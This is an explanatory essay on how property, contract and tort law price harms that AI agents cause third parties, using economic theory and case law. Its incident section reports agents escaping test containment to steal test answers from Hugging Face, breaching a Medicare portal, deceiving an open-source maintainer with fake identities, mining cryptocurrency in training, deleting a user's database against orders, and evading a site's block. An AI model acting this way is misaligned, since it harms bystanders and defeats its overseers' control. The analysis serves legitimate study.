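# Harms that AI agents impose on third parties while acting for users, and how law prices them

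## What an external harm is and how law can put a price on it

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and take actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. People and companies use agents to book travel, buy goods, negotiate, write and run software, and gather the data or computing power that a task needs. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. A third party is anyone who is neither the principal nor a supplier of the agent. An agent's actions can cause third parties to lose money, data or the use of their property while the principal gains. Whether they can get compensation depends on property law, contract law and tort law, which deals with civil wrongs other than broken contracts.

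*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes a hypothetical case of this kind, written by a working group of lawyers that IMDA convened. Alice tells her personal-assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs a document with her card details, but the cloud company's servers that store it are down for maintenance. Alice has told the agent to ask her before any high-impact action, but she is asleep and the class may fill, so the agent breaks into the servers to get her a place. The company suffers more downtime and loses money. Other people's files become public, and some of those people later lose money to identity thieves.

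### The parties

The same working group classified the people and companies involved with an agent by role. A model developer provides the language model that plans and reasons. Tooling providers supply the tools the agent acts with, such as software that clicks and types in a browser. Platform providers offer a place to build agents, and a system provider builds the agent there and sells it. A deployer puts the agent to work for its own organisation, and an end user gives it tasks. One company can fill several of these roles. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish the user who gives the agent its task, the deployer that puts it into service, and the developer that built the underlying model.

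An AI agent cannot itself pay for the harm it causes because it is not a legal person, and IMDA notes that nobody can meaningfully hold it accountable. Any price the law puts on harm therefore has to work through people, by influencing the instructions a user writes, the access a deployer grants and the safeguards a developer builds.

### A loss that the person choosing does not pay for

An external harm is a loss to a third party that the person deciding on the action does not have to pay for. If a court makes the user compensate a stranger in full, the stranger has still been injured, but the harm is no longer external because the user, who could have avoided it, now bears its cost. If the user pays $30 towards a $100 loss, the other $70 is still external.

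Suppose an agent can finish a task by an ordinary route or by a faster one that is worth $60 more to its user but costs a stranger $100, perhaps by tying up a server the stranger's business depends on. If the user doesn't have to pay for the harm, the user takes the faster route, and the two people together are $40 worse off. If the user must pay the full $100, the faster route would leave the user $40 worse off, so the user chooses the ordinary one. The stranger then loses nothing, and no money changes hands.

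This example is simplified, and many users would refuse to harm a stranger whatever the law charged. An agent may also pick the faster route without its user knowing. The comparison of costs still matters for what the user lets the agent do and for choices further up the chain. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) describes how a company about to launch an agent may skip a safety investment if it expects liability claims to cost less. He grants that ethics and reputation also influence companies, but financial incentives provide a baseline.

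### Losses that are easy to mistake for external harm

An external harm falls on someone other than the agent's user. When an agent deletes its user's files or overpays for the user's flight, the loss falls on someone who chose to rely on it and who can check its work, limit its access or switch to a better product. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that if such users were well informed, competition would push developers to improve without much help from liability law. Herbosch doubts that users of complex agents can be that well informed, so harm to users is still a legal problem, but a separate one from external harm. He contrasts these users with a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car and a patient whose doctor relies on an AI tool that the patient has never heard of. Leaving the loss with the cyclist or the patient cannot make them more careful about a system they do not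 know is there.

Competition also hurts people, but economists distinguish a real externality, which affects someone directly, from a pecuniary one, which works only through prices. *Notes on Externalities* illustrates the pecuniary kind with one bidder topping another for a chair at an auction. Suppose Jones values the chair at $450 and is about to get it for $400 when an agent bids $500 for a user who values it at $550. Jones loses the $50 he would have gained, but the seller gets $100 more and the user gains $50, so others gain more than he loses. Requiring every winning bidder to compensate the losers would keep goods from the people who value them most.

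The economist Arthur Pigou made the same point about producers in *The Economics of Welfare*. Whatever the old producers lose through lower prices, their customers gain. Pigou therefore called it a fallacy to argue, as some writers had, that the social cost of a better production method should include the value that existing plant loses because of it. That reasoning would also support making railways compensate canals and hindering electric lighting to protect town gas works. The offset between producers' losses and customers' gains depends on competition working reasonably well, and it applies only to harm caused by price changes. An agent that knocks the auction site offline so that Jones cannot bid injures him directly.

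A loss is also not external if the party who bears it has agreed to it. In Pigou's example, a landowner breeds game, and the rabbits overrun the land next door. Nobody compensates a neighbour who is a stranger, but a neighbour who is the landowner's tenant will already pay less rent because of the rabbits. A website that sells automated access to its data is like the tenant because it knows the burden and has set a price for it. Alice's cloud company is harder to classify. It had a service agreement and hosted documents that agents opened, but it had not agreed to a break-in. The people whose files leaked had no agreement with Alice or with the firm that sold her the agent.

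### Charging the cost, or bargaining over it

Pigou's account of why such harms persist fits agents closely. One person, while serving a second for payment, incidentally harms others who cannot enforce compensation. Pigou distinguished an activity's private net product, which is what it yields to the person investing in it, from its social net product, which counts the effects on everybody. In the example, the faster route has a private net product of $60 and a social net product of minus $40. Pigou argued that a better contract between the seller and the buyer cannot close that gap, because the harm falls on somebody outside the contract. An agreement between Alice and her agent's seller, for example, will not repair a stranger's credit record.

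Pigou proposed that the state tax activities that harm others without compensating them, and subsidize activities that benefit others without being paid for it. He cited the British duties on petrol and motor cars, which paid for the roads that cars wore out. Making injurers liable for damages gives them the same incentive as a tax of the same size, but the money goes to the victim.

The size of the charge matters because users gain different amounts from causing the same harm. If the harm is $100, a charge of $61 would stop a user who gains $60 but not one who gains $80. A charge of $200 would stop both, but it would also stop a user who gains $150, which is more than the harm. Only a charge equal to the harm stops every user who gains less than the harm without stopping those who gain more.

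External benefits complicate the pricing of harm. Suppose the faster route also brings $50 of benefit to other strangers, perhaps by revealing a software flaw that everyone can then fix. Its total benefits are now $110 against a harm of $100, but a user who gains $60 and faces a $100 charge will still decline it. Herbosch thinks such benefits are common with AI, since early systems teach developers how to build safer ones, and he sees them as a reason to charge developers and deployers somewhat less than the full harm. He acknowledges that the uncharged part would then fall on victims who could not have avoided it. Pigou paired taxes with bounties, which suggests the cleaner solution of charging the $100 and paying the $50 separately. Herbosch's proposal that insurance schemes or public subsidies cover part of the loss comes close to this.

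Ronald Coase raised a deeper objection in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Economists following Pigou had asked how to restrain the person doing harm. Coase replied that the harm is reciprocal, because protecting the third party hurts the user. He wrote that the problem is "to avoid the more serious harm" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes*, 2023).

His main illustration is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land. The first steer destroys one ton of crops a year, the second destroys two more, and the third destroys three more, with each ton worth $1. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, keeping the third steer adds $3 to what he must pay. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 for its removal, which the cattle-raiser gives up if he keeps the animal. The third steer costs him $3 either way, so he keeps the same number of cattle,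 and the liability rule changes only who pays whom.

In the $60 and $100 example, too, the agent takes the ordinary route whichever party holds the right. If the user has the right to take the faster route, the stranger will pay between $60 and $100 to prevent it. If the stranger has the right to refuse, the user will offer at most $60 for permission, which the stranger will not sell for less than $100.

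The modern form of this result is the Coase theorem. As Medema (2020) states it, resources go to efficient uses whoever holds the rights at first, if the parties are rational and transactions cost nothing. He adds further conditions for the *same* use to result whoever starts with the rights. Roughly, a person's wealth must not affect how much the right is worth to them, and a lack of money must not stop them from paying that much for it. For example, a stranger who stands to lose $100 but has only $50 cannot pay a user the $60 they would accept to stop.

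Coase also showed how a simple charge can go wrong. Suppose a field costs $10 to farm and yields a crop worth $12, of which the cattle destroy $3 worth. A farmer who is fully compensated still makes $2 and keeps planting, although leaving the field empty would avoid $3 of damage and forgo only $2 of profit. If the farmer and the cattle-raiser can bargain, the cattle-raiser pays the farmer to stop. In the agent example, if the stranger could have prevented the whole $100 loss by changing a setting at a cost of $10, the best outcome is for the stranger to change it and the user to take the faster route. A rule that charges the user and requires nothing of the stranger would not bring this about. IMDA's group raised a practical version of this problem when it asked whether websites should be expected to guard against agents, for instance with tests that only humans can pass.

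The force of the objection depends on whether the victim could have done anything about the harm and whether the parties could have struck a deal. To strike one, people have to discover whom to deal with, tell them so, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Coase thought these steps often cost enough to prevent the deal. When they do, the starting rights matter a great deal, because nobody will trade them to someone who values them more. Alice's agent acted at midnight against people she could not have named, so she could not have bargained with them beforehand. Agents that negotiate with one another may make some bargains cheaper, but only between parties who know that they have something to bargain over. Herbosch adds that experiments do not adequately confirm Coase's theorem, and that the unpredictability of AI systems makes it even harder to apply. Pigou's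 charge is therefore the better starting point for harm to unaware strangers, though Coase's warning still applies to victims who could easily have protected themselves.

### Consent or compensation

If the law gives the stranger a right, courts or legislators must still decide how strongly to protect it. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes three options. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take the right must first buy it from its owner at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take or destroy it without the owner's consent if they pay a sum set by a court or other public body. The law can also make a right inalienable, so that even a willing owner may not sell it.

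In the running example, a property rule leads to no deal, because the user gains only $60 from the faster route and the stranger would want at least $100 to allow it. A liability rule gives the same result only if the court sets the right damages. If the court awards $50, the user takes the faster route, pays the stranger, and keeps $10, while the stranger still loses $50.

Requiring consent every time can block sales that would benefit everyone. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that wants to turn a tract of land into a park. The tract has 1,000 owners, each of whom values a parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in all. The 100,000 townspeople value the park at $10 million. Everyone could gain from a sale, but each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, and if enough of them do, the town never gets its park. The town can avoid this problem by compelling the owners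 to sell at a publicly determined price. Accidents call for a liability rule for a related reason, since a driver cannot negotiate beforehand with every pedestrian the car might injure.

Calabresi and Melamed ask why the law does not simply charge a thief the value of what he took. One reason is that thieves are not always caught. A more important reason for Calabresi and Melamed is that a court can only approximate the value, so a thief's willingness to pay the court's figure does not prove that he values the thing more than its owner did. The thief also knew whose property he wanted and could have made an offer. The law therefore adds a penalty on top of the value, to stop people from turning every property rule into a liability rule whenever it suits them.

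Alice's agent did both kinds of harm. It broke into a particular company's servers, much as a thief breaks into a particular house. It also exposed the files of people whom neither it nor Alice had singled out, which looks more like an accident. A legal system may reasonably require the company's consent for access to its servers, but require only compensation for the people whose files were leaked.

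### Fault, no fault, and responsibility for others

Law that relies on compensation needs a rule for when someone owes it. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss of a sufficiently foreseeable kind. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable for harm they caused even if they took reasonable care.

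Negligence and strict liability lead to different results when preventing the harm would cost more than the harm itself. Under the Learned Hand test, one way courts judge care, they find fault only if prevention would have cost less than the expected harm. Giving up the faster route costs the user $60 and saves the stranger $100, so a user who knowingly allowed it would fail the test and owe damages. If the faster route were worth $150 instead, the user would pass the test, and under negligence the stranger would bear the $100 loss. Under strict liability, the user would still take the route but would pay the $100 and keep $50. As Herbosch points out, negligence also does little to limit how often people do something risky, since a careful user pays nothing for the harm that remains, however many times the agent runs.

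Vicarious liability makes one person answer for a wrong committed by another who acts for them, as an employer does for an employee. It covers a company whose employee carelessly deploys an AI agent. It is less certain to cover the agent's own conduct, because the doctrine requires a wrong committed by another person. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons, commenting on an official draft on the subject, noted that English law gives AI systems no legal personality, so an agent cannot be that person. Herbosch considers the whole comparison with employees misplaced.

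None of these rules settles which company in the supply chain should pay. Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Herbosch takes this to be the developer in most cases, but the user where the user understood the risk. When nobody can tell who it is, Calabresi and Melamed would choose the party best able to correct a mistaken choice through later bargains. That favours charging almost anyone in the chain before the stranger, who has no contract through which to pass the cost back. Developers, deployers and users have contracts with one another and can shift a misplaced cost among themselves, though the stronger party may shift it onto the weaker.

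Lawyers who have examined the existing rules are fairly confident in them. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement on unintended harm, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, found that English law can largely cope without a special regime for AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Most of IMDA's group took a similar view of the common law but expected claimants to struggle with the cost and difficulty of proof. A right to sue is worth less than a payment, and the user's calculation includes only the expected legal cost, which is what they can expect to pay after allowing for the chance of never being identified, sued or made to pay in full. If that amount is below $60, the user still gains by taking the faster route. When does the user have to pay the full $100 under existing law, and when do they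 pay less?

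## What AI agents have done to outsiders so far

The most serious publicly known incidents happened during tests by developers and evaluators, not during consumers' errands like Alice's. In most of them, the testers had given an agent a hard hacking exercise with its usual safeguards switched off, and the agent targeted people or companies that had no part in the exercise. Judging how far the law might put a price on such harm requires knowing what the agent's task was, who stood to gain, who lost and how much, and who has paid.

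### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the test without the filters that normally block such work, in an environment designed to keep the models off the open internet. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the test's solutions, and went into its database to get them.

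OpenAI, the principal here, was the only party that stood to gain from the intrusion, and it gained roughly nothing, because a developer learns little about a model's skill when the model has copied the answers. In the earlier example, by contrast, the faster route earns the user $60. OpenAI would presumably have forbidden the intrusion if anyone had asked. Since the intrusion was already unprofitable, the prospect of paying for the harm could have helped prevent it only by making better containment and monitoring worth their cost to OpenAI beforehand.

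*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face's own systems. The usual figure of about 700 agents comes from California's November lawsuit against OpenAI, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents took about 17,600 actions in total, most of which failed.

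Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company later found that the agents had also opened five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents also got into an internal database, production systems and a few source-code repositories. OpenAI said that the incident did not affect customer data, which is hard to reconcile with the five opened datasets unless OpenAI meant that nobody altered them.

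Most of the known cost was clean-up. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and had staff working around the clock, though its disclosure gives no dollar figure. It also recommended that users replace their access tokens and check their accounts. This probably took each user a few minutes, a loss that adds up across a large platform but is too small for any single user to sue over. OpenAI found that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services, using two to support the attack and only reading the other two. Forlini reported that one of the outsiders drawn in was a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

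As far as published accounts show, Hugging Face has paid for its own clean-up. OpenAI listed help with the investigation and special access to its models for defensive work, but mentioned no payment. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, though lack of malice would not by itself defeat a negligence claim. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the incident would raise questions about liability. The two companies also have business reasons to stay on good terms, which a victim with no ties to OpenAI would lack.

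Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI publicly identified its own models five days later. The delay was at least partly because OpenAI did not know at first that its models were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, records that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July asked it to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realized only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Until that exchange, Hugging Face had a possible claim for damages but no identified defendant.

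Fortune (2026) reported another case, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and said that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so.

### The Medicare portal

An AI agent breached an Australian government website after OpenAI's research team asked it to research public spending on medicine, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The request was ordinary and had nothing to do with hacking, but the agent was an internal one without the safeguards usual in public models.

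Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents a minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI again stood to gain, and this time the break-in itself may have been useful to it, because the non-public data might have improved the answer.

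Services Australia, a government agency, operated the portal. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the model saw patient records or personal information, or deleted anything. The direct loss therefore looks small, and the response probably cost more than the intrusion. Security staff worked overnight to confirm and repair the flaw, and the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. The loss may extend further, because Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

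The published accounts mention no compensation here either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would take advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. A prosecution might punish OpenAI or deter others, but it would not by itself pay for the overtime.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message the following afternoon. Neither organisation had detected the breach as it happened, and the agency seems to have learned of it only from OpenAI's email. Had OpenAI stayed silent, its expected legal cost would have been close to zero. Disclosure can therefore expose a company to legal costs it might otherwise never face.

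### A test that reached a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs of the exercise across seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

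In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. A member of the public was also suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

AISI did not want the agent to attack a bystander, and the attack did not improve its measurement of the models' abilities. The maintainer and other users of the site lost some time dealing with an agent that lied to them. GitHub, which hosts the project, had to help remove what the agent left behind. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm, and its report mentions no payment to anyone. By AISI's own account, the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. If the maintainer had been less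 vigilant, everyone who installed the software could have been harmed.

AISI handled the aftermath much faster than OpenAI did in the other two cases. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the first security alert and told GitHub and the affected users what had happened. But the agent had been active since 25 July, and AISI noticed only on the 28th, through general security monitoring rather than anything built to watch the test.

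### Did the model know that its target was real?

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, telling the model that they were real should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the episode. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nobody outside could be harmed.

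The added evidence did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample with all 16 additions in place. But after about four additions, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. The model could therefore draw the right conclusion from the evidence when asked, but this did not stop it from attacking.

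An outright ban worked much better. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues still found this troubling, though they noted that such limits would often appear in the model's instructions rather than in a summary of its work. A ban in the instructions might work better.

The result bears on what counts as reasonable care. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not previously clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Under the Learned Hand test, it is hard to justify omitting a precaution as easy as adding a sentence once people know that it helps. The instruction is not enough on its own, since an agent that ignores the ban in 12% of such cases also needs some technical barrier. On this evidence, a user who merely mentions that other people are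 involved, without telling the agent to leave them alone, has done very little to protect them.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the replay on seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Six of them frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. These six had reasoned explicitly about harm in 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, produced no attacks to analyse. That may reflect better conduct, but the researchers think it may be partly because the model more often suspected that it was being tested.

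### From tests to errands

These incidents give no usable estimate of how often agents that book, buy and negotiate for users harm outsiders. The testers had removed safeguards that public products have, and two of the three tasks were exercises in which the agent was supposed to hack into something. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to complete within its limits. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

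There is also a bias in the other direction, because developers have mostly looked for incidents in their own tests. The Medicare breach came to light when OpenAI reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as Information Age put it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases in which its Claude models entered real third parties' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which the models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from other tests and from training, and found no other case as severe. Another agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency while it was being trained.

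When a consumer's agent slows down a small firm's website, perhaps nobody has both the agent's log and the firm's complaint. Some of these losses may eventually appear in insurers' data. For now, the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that consumers' agents do little harm to outsiders, and perhaps better evidence that they have not yet done any dramatic harm.

Capable agents sometimes harm strangers while pursuing a task, without anyone telling them to, and that finding does carry over to consumer use. The Medicare case is the most relevant because the task was ordinary research, although the missing safeguards keep it from being a fair sample of consumer use. The difficulty of attribution also carries over and may get worse. In both OpenAI cases, one company was the user, deployer and developer, and it held complete records. Alice's cloud company would have to trace an unknown visitor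 back through a consumer, the firm that sold her the agent and the developer of the underlying model.

Losses to an agent's own user are much easier to trace than losses to outsiders. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was building an application with it and had told it to make no further changes. Lemkin knew at once which product had done it and complained in public. Within days, Replit's chief executive apologized, promised a refund and announced new safeguards, and Lemkin recovered the data. The agent had overstepped its instructions much as the ones in the tests did. But Replit had strong commercial reasons to put things right without waiting for a court, because Lemkin had an audience and, unlike the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive, was a paying customer.

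### Whether people cheat more through an agent

In all three main incidents, the agent overstepped without its principal's knowledge. But a user may also welcome the overstepping, or word a request to invite it. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). They ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. Most of the studies were built on a task in which participants see a die roll and report the result. Higher reports earn more money, so participants can profit by lying.

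Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how they could instruct it. One group wrote rules for what to report for each roll. A second group chose the example data the machine would learn from. A third only set a goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported for themselves, compared with about 75% of those who gave an agent explicit rules. The figure was lower still among those who chose training data, and only 12% to 16% among those who set a goal on a dial. Moving the dial towards profit has the same effect as writing a rule that turns a two into a six, but only the rule requires the person to spell out the lie.

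Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions in ordinary language to either a human agent or a large language model. The participants did not consistently ask the models for more cheating than they asked of people. But human agents mostly refused fully dishonest instructions, even though refusing cost them money, while the models mostly complied. Warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance, especially when they named the specific act, but usually did not eliminate it. The models in these studies are now old, and current ones may refuse more often.

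These experiments measure people's willingness to take small sums from a research budget or, in one variant, to evade tax on their earnings from the study. People may well be more careful with an identifiable stranger's livelihood. But users can seldom identify the strangers their commercial agents affect, and they usually instruct those agents by stating a goal, which is the form of delegation that produced the least honesty.

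The finding suggests that delegating to an agent weakens users' own reluctance to harm strangers, which restrains them alongside the law. Suppose a user would not harm a stranger with their own hands for less than $70. They would not take the faster route, worth $60 to them, even with no legal liability. If handing the job to an agent halves that amount to $35, they would take the route unless the expected legal cost were at least $25. Deterrence would then depend more on the law, in cases where the injured party may have trouble finding out whom to sue.

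## Property law: entering systems and taking resources

To finish a task, an agent may need a server to run on, a login, data, money, a restaurant table or a stranger's attention. Property law lets owners keep others away from what they own, or make them pay for interfering with it. It can therefore price an agent's taking of a resource only if somebody owns that resource.

Computing power belongs to whoever owns or rents the machines. Courts will protect an identifiable sum of money. A customer has a contractual right to use an online account, while the platform owns the servers behind it. Copyright may cover a photograph in a database, and privacy or confidentiality law may cover a medical record, but nobody owns a bare fact. Nobody owns another person's time either. A restaurant controls its tables, and a diner has no right to one until the restaurant accepts the booking.

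### Conversion and trespass to chattels

Conversion is the civil counterpart of theft. In most American states, the claimant must show that they owned a thing or had a right to possess it, that they suffered damage, and that the defendant intentionally exercised control over the thing in a way inconsistent with the claimant's right. The interference must be serious enough to justify making the defendant pay the thing's full value. An honest mistake is not a defence. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a company that registered internet addresses had transferred one to a fraudster because of a forged letter. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the address was property and that the company could be liable even though the fraudster had deceived it.

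A user who tells an agent to move a stranger's cryptocurrency into the user's own wallet fits the description of conversion, even if the user sincerely believes they own the coins. Copying data fits it badly, because the owner still has the original. English law is narrower still, since the House of Lords limited conversion to tangible things in *OBG v Allan* (2007).

Trespass to chattels covers lesser interference with movable property, such as a server. A defendant is liable for intentionally using or meddling with the property without consent, but only if this causes real harm by damaging it, impairing it or depriving the owner of its use for a substantial time. The owner can recover damages only for that harm.

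Two California cases show what courts count as harm to a computer system. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a price-comparison company's software accounted for up to about 1.5% of the requests eBay received. A federal court ordered the company to stop, partly because others would do the same if it were allowed to continue, and their combined traffic might slow the site. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent six mass emails criticizing Intel to as many as 35,000 of its staff. The California Supreme Court found no trespass because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor slowed them. Intel's real complaint was about the time its staff spent reading the emails, which could not support the claim because staff time is not a chattel.

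In the running example, the faster route ties up a server that a stranger's business depends on. That is enough harm for trespass to chattels, and the stranger could recover the $100 by proving the rest of the claim. If 2,000 users each send an agent that costs a website five cents, the site also loses $100, but no single user has done enough harm to be liable. The reasoning in *eBay* would help the site much more against one company sending all the traffic than against 2,000 unconnected users.

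Both torts also require an intentional act. Bidder's Edge meant its software to visit eBay. Alice, whose agent broke into a cloud company's servers to get her a place in a class, did not know that the servers were down or that the agent would force its way in. Lawyers also count a result as intended if the defendant was substantially certain that it would follow. That test would cover a user who had watched an agent do the same thing before, but it probably would not cover Alice.

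### The processors at Alibaba

A research team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported a case that tests these rules. While the team was training an agent model called ROME, the company's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but then matched the times of the alerts to the agent's own activity. The agent had opened a hidden connection from one server to an outside address and diverted processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had instructed it to do either, and neither helped with its assigned tasks.

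The team was entitled to use the processors, so the diversion raised costs for the agent's own principal. Suppose the agent had taken over eight processors that another customer was renting at $3 an hour each, and had run them for ten hours. The customer would have lost $240 of computing. Trespass to chattels fits this loss fairly well, because the customer could not use the machines during those hours. Conversion is a poor fit, because the processors stayed in place and worked normally afterwards. In *Lund v. Commonwealth* (1977), Virginia's highest court overturned a student's conviction for stealing computer time because time and services were not goods anyone could carry away. The legislature later changed the statute.

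The requirement of intention would still be an obstacle, because nobody at the company decided to mine anything. The customer might do better with a claim for unjust enrichment, which depends on what the defendant gained rather than what they meant to do. But if the coins were worth $40, the customer might recover only $40 of the $240.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies even when an intruder damages nothing and takes nothing away. It is a criminal law that also lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a claimant using the provision most relevant to agents must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond the access allowed, obtained information from a protected computer, and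 caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Practically any machine on the internet counts as a protected computer.

The intrusion into Hugging Face seems to meet every element but the first. The agents entered a database without permission and read it, and emergency work by outside forensic specialists can easily cost more than $5,000. But Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a general consensus that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is likely to have violated the Act, in part because no human decided to break in. By contrast, the courts upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program took down parts of the early internet in 1988, because he had meant to access the computers, even though he had not meant to cause the damage. By the same logic, a user who sends an agent into a rival's server cannot use the defense that the resulting crash was an accident, while a user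 who only asked for research on medicine spending has a good defense.

Courts have also narrowed what counts as unauthorized. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not violated the Act by looking up a licence plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public web pages was not access without authorization. The Act therefore works best for areas protected by a password or similar barrier. A customer's account on a shopping site is protected this way, but the customer has the password, and the Act does not specify whether the customer may give it to an agent that the site has banned.

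### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep the agent out of its store, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it. Browsers normally send websites a short text identifying themselves. Comet sent the same text as Google Chrome, so Amazon could not tell the agent from a person and could not easily turn it away.

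In a letter on 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop. It complained that the agent did not let customers add products to an existing delivery, and that Perplexity was putting customers' data at risk while evading identification. Amazon sued four days later, alleging a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (complaint quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser*, 2025). Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising and upselling.

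Of these alleged losses, stolen customer data would be a plain external harm, but lost advertising is closer to the price effects that Pigou refused to count. A shopper who buys one item and leaves without seeing an advertisement deprives Amazon of a chance to sell, but so does a shopper who sticks to a list.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She barred Perplexity from using agents to enter Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to operate on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. She reasoned that the customers' permission did not matter once Amazon had refused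 permission. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

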